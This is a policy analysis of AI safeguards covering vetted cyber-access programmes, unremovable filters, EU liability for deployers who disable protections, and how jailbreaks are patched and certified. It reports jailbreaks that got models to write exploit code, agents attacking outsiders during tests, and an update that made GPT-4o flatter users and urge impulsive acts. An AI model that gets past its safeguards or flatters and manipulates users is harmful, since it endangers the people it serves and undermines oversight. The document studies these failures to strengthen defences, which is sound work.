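### Vetted access with extra oversight

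Vetted access depends on who the users are and what they plan to do. Anthropic's *Cyber Verification Program* has had three tiers since October 2026.

| Tier | Work it allows | Who can apply | Most users per organisation | Target for a decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Access | Incident response, malware analysis, checking reported flaws | Organisations and individuals | No default limit | Two days |
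| Red Team Access | Authorised break-in tests, writing code that exploits flaws | Organisations | 75 | Two weeks |
| Specialized Access | Authorised tests of critical systems, such as power grids | Organisations | 25 | None |

Red Team applicants must attest that they use phishing-resistant logins, run background checks and control their staff's devices and outgoing network traffic. They also need proof of real security work, such as a testing accreditation. Anthropic and the US government jointly review every application for Specialized Access. If an organisation on Anthropic's developer platform exceeds its user limit, all its workspaces lose the extra access until it is back within the limit. The programme relaxes only the cybersecurity safeguards, so a member who asks about dangerous biology faces the same safeguards as anyone else.

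OpenAI's equivalent began as Trusted Access for Cyber and is now called Daybreak on its application form. According to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, individual members have needed a login key tied to a physical device since September 2026. Those without one return to standard access.

Vetting can reject honest applicants and admit dishonest ones. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, warns in *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) that applicants can fabricate credentials, change employers after approval or abuse their access from inside a legitimate organisation. Suppose 1,000 people apply, ten of them criminals, and the vetting rejects eight of the criminals and 10% of the honest applicants. It turns away 99 honest people and admits two criminals, who then have a more dangerous tool than the public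 does. OpenAI's *Request Daybreak Access* says the company does not expect its checks to prevent all misuse.

Because of such failures, GovAI's *Towards a Common Standard for Evaluating Frontier AI Safeguards Against Biological Misuse* recommends compensating oversight. For instance, a vetted biologist might get fewer refusals while the developer keeps the conversations and has someone review suspicious ones. In cybersecurity, Anthropic similarly requires members to let it retain their data and, by default, has people review what its automated systems flag.

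Organisations that already have a retention exemption for Anthropic's Fable or Mythos models can join without having their data kept. Amazon's Bedrock service doesn't yet support the human review, so Anthropic admits only these exempt organisations there. Members on Bedrock therefore get looser safeguards without the oversight that is supposed to compensate for them. An auditor should ask what replaces the review, even though these may all be careful companies.

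The Frontier Model Forum points out that vetting burdens small organisations most, since they may not have the staff to meet strict requirements. Mistaken refusals can also be hard to correct. In *"Trusted Access for Cyber" Failing Verification despite Persona Success*, a thread on OpenAI's user forum, a member posted a support reply that ruled out retries and appeals. Anthropic lets rejected applicants try again after seven days, but according to an earlier October version of its *Cyber Verification Program*, it may refuse them for reasons they can't fix, such as the risk that a government could compel access.

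An auditor should sample approved files and check that the promised controls exist, since an attestation is only the applicant's word. Other useful evidence includes the number of grants withdrawn and the time between an automated flag and a human decision.

Even perfect vetting assesses only the user. The AI Security Institute is about as well vetted as a user can be, and its test agents still attacked outsiders in July 2026. A trusted-access configuration for agents therefore needs its own test of how the model behaves.

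### Safeguards that no customer can change

In the strictest arrangement, the provider runs the safeguard on its own servers and offers no off switch. Anthropic does this with the classifiers in Fable, and Google with its filter for child sexual abuse material. Deployers can't remove the protection by accident or under commercial pressure. But the safeguard also blocks people with a good reason to see the material, and some of them will go elsewhere, as Hugging Face's investigators did. If enough people switch to unprotected models, this arrangement could raise d instead of lowering it.

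Such a lock can still fail through an outage, a jailbreak, a reseller that doesn't apply it or a member of the provider's staff. The provider can also decide to remove it. SecureBio's *Preparing for the “Bio Mythos” Moment* describes Anthropic's decision to give selected defenders early access to a powerful model as an "ad hoc success", because it depended on one company choosing to act responsibly. If a standard accepts a lock instead of a test, removing the lock should end the certification.

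The auditor should try to switch off the safeguard through every interface and reseller, and ask which employees can switch it off and whether any of them can do so alone. The auditor should also review outage records. If requests go through unchecked whenever the classifier crashes, customers get the baseline model, and the provider needs to know how that model behaves. A written ban is no substitute for a technical one. Anthropic prohibits extortion and denial-of-service attacks in every tier of its programme, but an auditor would still need to find out which of these requests its systems block.

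### Good reasons to remove a safeguard

People besides forum moderators also need filters lifted. A doctor treating an overdose may need to know what dose of a drug is lethal, a question a suicidal person might also ask. A vaccine researcher may ask how a virus evades immunity, and safety researchers need to see what a model does without its filters. Security teams have to confirm that a flaw is real before they ask a hospital to shut down a system and fix it.

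These cases are the best argument for requiring locks rather than a minimum baseline score. A provider can lift a filter for the doctor and leave it on for everyone else. If the developer has trained the model to refuse, the doctor gets the same refusal as a stranger, unless the developer supplies another version of the model or has trained it to respond to a flag on the account. A standard that requires more protection in the model itself therefore leaves less room for such exceptions.

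Most of these users need only a small exception. The moderators need the filter for hateful input switched off, but they don't need help with explosives. Their tool can also return a label, such as "racist abuse", without showing anyone the model's own text. Anthropic makes a similar distinction for companies that build security products on its less restricted models. It accepts applications for defensive products whose customers can't direct the model or see its raw output, but not yet for products in which customers write their own prompts. The garden chain's public chat assistant would hardly qualify for any of these exceptions.

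### Who answers for a changed system

Suppose the garden chain's filter keeps blocking questions about rat poison. The chain gets approval from its cloud company and turns the filter off. Later, the assistant tells a shopper to mix two cleaning products, and the fumes put her in hospital. The chain removed the protection, the cloud company allowed it, and the developer supplied a model that gives unsafe answers without a filter.

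The EU AI Act has a rule for deployers who change a system, but it covers only high-risk uses. Under the European Commission's *Article 25* text, as amended in July 2026, a deployer takes on the provider's duties in three situations:

- It puts its own name on a high-risk system.
- It substantially modifies a high-risk system that remains high-risk.
- It changes the purpose of another system so that it becomes high-risk.

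Advice on slug pellets is unlikely to be high-risk, so Article 25 gives the chain no new duties. If the chain used the same assistant to rank job applicants, it would probably become the provider of a high-risk system. The provider's duties start on 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and on 2 August 2028 for safety components in regulated products, according to Mayer Brown's *EU AI Act News* (2026).

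Even in a high-risk system, switching off a filter may not count as a substantial modification. The Act defines one as a change that the provider did not foresee in its original assessment and that affects the system's compliance or purpose. A provider that documents an off switch has arguably foreseen its use. The deployer could then remove the protection without taking on the provider's duties. A standard could close this gap by requiring the original assessment to cover every setting the provider offers.

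When a deployer becomes the provider, the original company has to give it technical documentation, known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. Poor behaviour without filters is surely a known limitation, at least if someone has measured it. The original company does not have this duty if it has clearly specified that customers must not turn its system into a high-risk one. According to datalawgy, in *Commission´s Draft Guidelines on the Classification of High-Risk AI Systems*, a line in the terms of service is not enough to keep high-risk uses out of a product's intended purpose if the company's marketing promotes those uses.

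Under separate guidance from the European Commission (2025), companies that modify a general-purpose model count as providers only if they significantly change its generality, capabilities or systemic risk. As a rough test, the modification must use more than a third of the computing power used to train the original. Switching off a filter uses none of that computing power, and even the heaviest attack in *Deep Ignorance* used only about 0.05% as many tokens as the original training. Someone could therefore remove a model's protection with about one six-hundredth of the computing power in the Commission's test.

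The one-third figure is only indicative, and the guidelines are not legally binding, as the European Commission's *General FAQ* notes. A regulator could still argue that removing refusals changes the systemic risk. But according to Orrick's *Downstream Modification of GPAIMs* (2025), neither the Act nor the guidelines settle who must make sure a modified model complies when the modification doesn't create a new model.

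The European Commission is stricter about the original developer. A company can't use its safeguards to avoid the extra duties for models with systemic risk, the strictest category, because the Commission holds that the model still poses the risk and that safeguards count only as a way of managing it. This isn't a baseline requirement, however.

From 2 December 2026, the EU will prohibit developers from supplying AI systems without reasonable measures to stop them from making child sexual abuse material or intimate images of people who haven't consented, Mayer Brown reports. It will also prohibit deployers from using a system for that purpose. Regulators will have to decide whether a filter that any customer can switch off is a reasonable measure.

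None of this settles the shopper's case, which then depends on ordinary liability law and the contract. OpenAI's terms for vetted cybersecurity customers show how much responsibility a contract can shift to the customer. The customer is responsible for everything done with its approved credentials. If it breaks the rules and a third party makes OpenAI pay, the customer must cover the cost, without the usual limit on its liability. OpenAI can also cut off access without a refund. Similar terms would give the garden chain a strong reason to leave the filter on.

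However, this kind of promise protects the supplier but not the shopper, and it is worth only what the customer can pay. If a small firm with $200,000 causes $2 million of damage, most of the damage goes uncompensated or someone else pays for it. A standard could require insurance before a provider lets such a firm remove a safeguard.

In the garden case, the chain should bear most of the responsibility because it could have asked for a narrower exception for rat poison. This assumes the chain knew what it was giving up. If the developer had measured the 35% and not disclosed it, or the cloud company had approved the change without asking, they should share the blame.

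### When a lock is enough

For a downloaded model, the only possible lock is a licence that forbids removing the add-ons, and the developer can't see a breach.

Stolen credentials can also defeat a lock, because the provider's systems treat the thief as an approved user. Anthropic has required vetted organisations to replace their access keys at least every seven days, and it is phasing out long-lived keys. These measures limit the damage but don't prevent it. The median GPT-6.2 Astra run in the AI Security Institute's hacking test took 15.4 hours. At that pace, a thief with a new seven-day key would have time for ten such attacks in a row, and for many more if they ran at the same time. Monitoring might catch the thief before the key expires.

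A stolen model is worse because the thief has a permanent copy without any of the provider's add-on safeguards. A good baseline score would help only if the thief didn't alter the model, so the helpful-only result and the company's security for its weights matter more.

| Deployment | Could a lock replace a minimum baseline score? |
|---|---|
| Hosted product with fixed safeguards that block requests when they fail | Yes, while the lock holds on every route to the model |
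| Moderation tool that returns only labels | Yes, if users can't see or direct the model's text |
| Hosted model whose filters customers can turn off | No, because customers can reach the baseline |
| Same model, with approval needed to turn filters off | Only for narrow exceptions, and the approver needs the baseline result |
| Vetted access to an agent that can act on the internet | No, because the model may do harm that its user never asked for |
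| Open-weight model | No |

The garden chain could qualify for the first row if it rented a model with fixed safeguards. Its shoppers would then avoid the extra refusals that came with retraining the model to pass a 10% limit. The developer should still measure and report the baseline, because its own staff can access that version of the model and the chain may later ask to have a filter removed.

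## Adjust the requirement for software that can be patched

A new jailbreak can get past a classifier even when the provider keeps it locked on. Opponents of a baseline requirement argue that such faults matter less in software than in cars. A car with a badly designed air bag may stay on the road for 15 years, and even after a recall its owner has to bring it in. The developer of a hosted model can correct it for everyone at once, within days. On this view, a regulator should worry less about how a model scores before release with its safeguards off and more about how quickly the developer repairs faults.

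The argument applies only to deployments that a patch can reach. If the garden chain has turned off the developer's classifier, improving that classifier won't protect the chain's shoppers. The developer also can't recall a copy of the model that the chain has downloaded.

| What the developer patches | Hosted model, filters on | Hosted model, filters off | Copy the customer runs, with updates | Downloaded copy, never updated |
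|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classifier | Works at once | No effect | Works once installed, if left on | No effect |
| The model itself | Works, unless the deployer stays on an old version | Works, unless the deployer stays on an old version | Works once installed | No effect |

### What a slow or partial repair costs

The harm from a fault is roughly the number of harmful answers it causes each day multiplied by the number of days until someone detects and repairs it. If a new jailbreak produces ten harmful answers a day and the developer takes four days to detect and repair the fault, the total is 40 harmful answers.

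Now suppose 30% of use runs on copies that nobody ever updates. Three harmful answers a day continue for the other 361 days of the year, which adds 1,083 and brings the total to about 1,120. In general, the total over a period of T days is

r × t + u × r × (T − t)

where r is the daily number of harmful answers, t the days until detection and repair, and u the share of use on copies that miss the repair. Changing one input at a time shows which ones matter.

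| Change to the example | Harmful answers in a year |
|---|---|
| None | about 1,120 |
| Repair in one day instead of four | about 1,100 |
| Copies that miss the repair fall from 30% of use to 10% | about 400 |
| Stronger built-in protection halves the rate on every copy | about 560 |
| Every copy gets the repair | 40 |

Once a large share of copies misses the repair, a faster repair makes little difference. The example overstates the harm if people gradually stop using old copies. If use of those copies halves every six months, the total is about 625.

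For a purely hosted model, the opponents' argument is much stronger, because the fault causes only 40 harmful answers in total. But more faults will be found, and if someone finds a new one every month and each takes four days to repair, they will cause 480 harmful answers a year. Built-in protection can reduce the harm from faults that nobody has found yet, which a patch can't do.

### Two repairs of hosted models

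OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the main model in ChatGPT, on Thursday 24 April 2025. The new version flattered users, encouraged their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. By Sunday OpenAI could see that something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the damage, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. The episode lasted about five days, and OpenAI took more than half of that time to notice the problem, according to the timeline in its *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, so five days was long enough to affect a great many people.

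The quickest fix changed the system prompt, an add-on, so it would not have helped a deployer who wrote its own. The full repair replaced the model itself within a day, which counts against the common assumption that only add-ons are quick to change. However, restoring an older version works only if the fault is new. A weakness that every earlier version shares needs retraining.

The second case began when Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026. Amazon researchers then found a way past its safeguards and got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, for one of them, to write code showing how to exploit it. After learning of their report, the US government barred foreign nationals on 12 June from using Fable 5 and its less restricted twin, Mythos 5. Anthropic couldn't check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*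 (2026).

A provider can evidently withdraw a hosted model within hours. The order arrived at 5:21 pm Eastern time, according to Appwrite, a software company that relayed Anthropic's statement. Willison (2026), a programmer whose script was sending the model a greeting about once a minute, lost access at 9:59 pm.

The model was unavailable for almost three weeks. Before it returned on 1 July, Anthropic trained a new classifier that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases but also raises more false alarms during routine coding and debugging. Customers of Amazon's, Google's and Microsoft's clouds waited longer for access than people who used Anthropic's own services.

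The seriousness of the fault is disputed. According to *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), by the Washington think tank CNAS, the government acted after Anthropic did not immediately fix the jailbreak and disable access. Anthropic objected that recalling models over narrow jailbreaks would essentially halt new releases across the industry, Market Realist's *Why Was ‘Fable 5’ Banned?* reported. When Anthropic later tested other models, all of them, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration.

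Some of those weeks were spent on talks with the government, so the case is weak evidence of how long a repair takes. It is more useful as evidence of what a repair covers. Anthropic described a fix to a classifier, which had no effect when the same model was used without that classifier. A set of US organisations regained access to Mythos 5 after the government approved this on 26 June, and the main protection in their case was choosing who could use it.

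### How long reported jailbreaks stay open

The fastest documented repair was to ChatGPT Agent, in which OpenAI fixed the flaws CAISI had found within one business day. Aurascape (2025), a security company, reported another flaw in the same product on 4 August 2025 and said OpenAI patched it within two weeks. But CAISI's attack depended partly on ordinary software flaws, which engineers can often fix with a small change to the code. A jailbreak exploits what a model or classifier has learned, so there may be no single line of code to correct.

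Fixes for safeguards seem to vary more. Between May and August 2025, AISI sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports on its protections against biological misuse. Some led to product changes, others to better policy enforcement or more classifier training. OpenAI did not publish how long any of the fixes took. In a later test of GPT-5.5, AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak that worked on every harmful cybersecurity request OpenAI supplied. The Decoder reported that OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, but that a configuration problem kept AISI from checking whether the final version worked.

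Some reports of flaws do not lead to a fix. On 6 March 2025, the CERT Coordination Center, an American body that passes reports of software flaws to the companies affected, began notifying AI companies of two widely effective jailbreaks, which it published 50 days later. Its notice, *Various GPT services are vulnerable to two systemic jailbreaks* (2025), lists seven companies, six of which had sent no statement. The notice also mentions that various companies had altered their services, but does not name them or give dates. In the same year, researchers at Ben-Gurion University found that a jailbreak known for more than seven months still worked on many leading models, according to Futurism.

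*AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* (Barton-Cooper and Gleave, 2026) explains why better figures are scarce. Most developers have no proper channel for reporting jailbreaks, and most existing programmes require researchers to keep jailbreaks secret even after they are fixed. In October 2025 Barton-Cooper sent xAI evidence of a jailbreak that produced instructions for a chemical weapon, and got only an automated reply. Barton-Cooper and Gleave want an independent clearing house to publish how long jailbreaks take to fix in each model. Gleave runs FAR.AI, which tests models for developers, so he has an interest in more outside testing, but the proposal is modest and copies what computer security has done for decades.

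Companies have much more reason to publicise fast repairs than slow ones, so the published times don't show that developers usually repair jailbreaks in days. A standard that gives credit for patching should require developers to disclose the unpublished repair times too, measured from the first report of a jailbreak to the day a tester confirms the repair.

The standard should also define what counts as a repair. Timm and colleagues expected word-for-word copies of public jailbreaks to work poorly, because providers patch the ones that circulate widely. They found the underlying mechanism more useful and rebuilt it in a new form. Blocking only the reported wording repairs very little, so the test that confirms a repair should include variants the developer has not seen.

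### What an update does to a certificate

A certificate covers only the version someone tested. Between May 2024 and early May 2025, OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT without changing its name. A certificate for any one version would have lasted about ten weeks.

A new version can lose protection in subjects the developer wasn't working on. When Timm and colleagues compared Grok 4.5 with Grok 4.3, the number of universal jailbreaks their expert found for biology fell from ten to none. In the other four subjects, the number stayed about the same or rose. A regulator who retested only biology would have recorded a clear improvement and missed the results in the other subjects.

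Ordinary testing can miss such a loss, as it did with OpenAI's GPT-4o update. The update did well in the company's standard tests and in a small user trial. Its excessive agreement with users seems to have come from a combination of changes that each looked beneficial, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Some expert testers felt that the model was slightly off, but OpenAI had no test for excessive agreement and released the update anyway.

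Developers also loosen safeguards on purpose. Anthropic's *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) reports that the company narrowed those safeguards on 7 August 2026, which cut the number of biology questions passed to a weaker model by about 85%. Version 5.1 is allowed to look for software vulnerabilities but not to write exploits for them, according to Anthropic's *Made with Fable 5.1*. Finding vulnerabilities was the main reason Fable 5 was suspended in June. Both changes may well have been right, since the earlier settings blocked many legitimate users, but a certificate issued in July would no longer have described the product.

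Retraining is the least predictable change. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks* (2026) reports a test of 3,212 prompts on twelve models. Only 151 of them (4.7%) worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and another 215 hardly ever worked on any. The remaining 89% worked on some models and not others, or only some of the time. A list of jailbreaks that failed against the old version is therefore a poor guide to which ones will fail against the new one.

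The baseline result can stay valid through many updates, which reduces the need for retesting. If the developer changes only a classifier, the full stack needs a new test but the baseline doesn't, because testers measure the baseline with the classifier removed. For a product whose filters change every few weeks, the baseline may be the result on the certificate that stays valid longest, which is a reason to measure it even if customers can't turn off any safeguards.

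| Change | What to test again | When |
|---|---|---|
| New or retrained model | Everything, including the baseline | Before release |
| Return to an earlier version already tested | The full stack, if the add-ons have changed since | Soon after |
| Extra filter added beside the old ones | The full stack, including harmless requests | Soon after |
| Classifier retrained to stop a known attack | The full stack in every subject it covers | Soon after, if urgent |
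| Classifier loosened, or a type of request newly allowed | The full stack in the subjects affected | Before release |
| New off switch, default or reseller | The weakest configuration customers can now choose | Before release |
| No change, but a serious new jailbreak appears | The full stack and the baseline, against that jailbreak | At once |

Developers should be able to release an urgent repair before it is tested, provided it is tested by a set deadline soon afterward. If a test takes ten days and the fault causes ten harmful answers a day, waiting for the result allows 100 more. The safest urgent repair is an extra filter added to the existing ones, because it is very unlikely to let through anything they block. A retrained classifier may stop the new attack but miss an old one that it used to catch.

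A retest also has to include enough requests to detect a decline. Suppose an update raises the garden assistant's baseline from 35% to 45%. With 200 requests per version, a tester would miss the difference about half the time. To catch it four times in five, the tester would need about 375 requests per version.

Both versions must be given the same test. In the first full release of MLCommons' jailbreak benchmark, jailbreaks raised the rate of unsafe responses from 11.08% to 18.65%, a gap of 7.57 points. The trial release had reported a gap of 19.8 points for text models. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) warns against interpreting the smaller gap as an improvement in safety, because the models, prompts, attacks and graders had all changed. A certifier who updates the test should run the old test once more alongside the new one.

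### Three schemes for products that change after sale

The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers connected devices and software. Manufacturers must supply products with secure default settings and a way to restore them. They must repair vulnerabilities throughout a support period, normally at least five years. Where suitable, security updates must install automatically unless the user opts out. Under the Act as adopted, most of these duties begin on 11 December 2027, but since 11 September 2026 manufacturers have had to send a first warning within 24 hours of learning that attackers are exploiting a flaw.

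The Act requires manufacturers to deliver security updates separately from new features where technically feasible, so that customers can install a fix without other changes. This duty would suit AI well. A garden chain could then install a better classifier without also accepting a new model or looser rules. The Act itself won't require this for most AI safeguards, because it covers the security of products, not harmful advice, and many purely online services fall outside it.

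UN Regulation 156, adopted in 2020, governs software updates for vehicles in the EU, Japan and some other places. An authority first audits the manufacturer's process for managing updates and issues a certificate that lasts up to three years. The manufacturer then checks whether each update affects anything covered by the vehicle's approval. If it does, the manufacturer may need an extension or a new approval. An identification number links the software to its approval. If a wireless update fails, the vehicle must return to its previous software version or go into a safe state.

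An identification number of this kind would have distinguished the successive versions of GPT-4o. The scheme's weakness is that the manufacturer judges which updates matter. That judgment is easier to make for brakes than for a language model, where a change meant to please users can affect how the model responds to someone in distress.

Under a 2022 law, the US Food and Drug Administration can approve some changes to medical devices in advance. The maker submits a plan that describes the changes, how it will develop and test each one, and what could go wrong. Once the agency accepts the plan, the maker can release changes that follow it and pass its tests without a new application, though changes outside the plan may need one.

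Such a plan would suit monthly retraining of a classifier, but it would not cover replacing the underlying model. The developer might promise to release each new version of the classifier only if it stops at least as many known attacks as the last one and wrongly blocks no more than 2% of ordinary pesticide questions. The plan only has to specify how the developer will respond to new jailbreaks and what counts as passing, so it doesn't have to list next year's jailbreaks, which nobody can do in advance.

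Of the three schemes, the Cyber Resilience Act is the most useful for getting repairs onto customers' machines, Regulation 156 for tying an approval to a version, and the American scheme for avoiding repeated applications. None of them excuses a product from its initial requirements because the maker can patch it later. This weakens the case of opponents who want patching to replace a baseline test, although the schemes mostly judge products as supplied, not with their protections removed.

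### Rules for three kinds of deployment

The case for giving credit for patching is strongest for a hosted model whose safeguards customers can't switch off. The standard could require the developer to pass the full-stack test and report a baseline score, but set no minimum for that score as long as the developer meets repair deadlines. The deadlines should depend on severity. Anthropic has drafted a severity scale from 0 to 4, based on how much a jailbreak adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how easily someone can turn it into an attack and how easily others could find it. The score can go up if no repair is likely soon. A regulator might allow one day for level 4, a week for level 3 and a month for level 2, and require the developer to withdraw the affected function if it misses the deadline.

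Someone other than the developer should check the scores. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that companies have an incentive to understate severity, and the Fable 5 dispute shows how far a company and a government can disagree. The developer should also repair or retire old versions and apply each repair at every reseller. If customers can turn the filters off, repairs to the filters don't reach those who do, so the credit should no longer apply. The model would then need a minimum baseline score for the most severe harms.

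Some customers run a model on their own machines while the developer keeps sending updates. A hospital may do this to keep patients' records in the building. For these copies, the standard could borrow automatic updates from the Cyber Resilience Act and add an expiry date. If a copy stops working normally 30 days after missing a repair, the 30% of use in the earlier example adds 90 harmful answers instead of 1,083, bringing the year's total to 130. A hospital can't have its software stop working overnight, so an expired copy should fall back to a limited set of safe functions. The model should also have to meet a minimum baseline score for severe harms, because the hospital's administrator may be able to disable the add-ons, and a customer who blocks updates may also get around the expiry date.

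Open-weight models should get no credit for patching. The developer should run both the baseline and the worst-case test before release. It can still publish a corrected version later, which helps deployers who are willing to switch. *JailMeter* (2026) tried 11 known jailbreak methods on 12 Llama and GPT models and found that the methods generally succeeded less often on newer models. A company that hosts an open-weight model for others controls its own copy, so it should have the same repair deadlines as any other host.

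Opponents can fairly reply that an old copy's danger to the outside world may shrink. Anthropic's draft scale illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. If a jailbreak had gotten a model to find the flaw before anyone else could, it would have been severe. The same jailbreak would score zero today because every scanner detects the flaw. This reasoning applies to attackers who have other tools, but a shopper who asks an old copy about mixing cleaning products is in as much danger in the copy's fifth year as in its first.

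The weights never change, so no update can invalidate their certificate, but a new jailbreak can. When that happens, the certifier should mark the certificate as withdrawn and name any corrected version. Sites that distribute models could show that notice beside the download. This would warn companies that are still choosing a model, but not those that have already downloaded it and don't check the site again.
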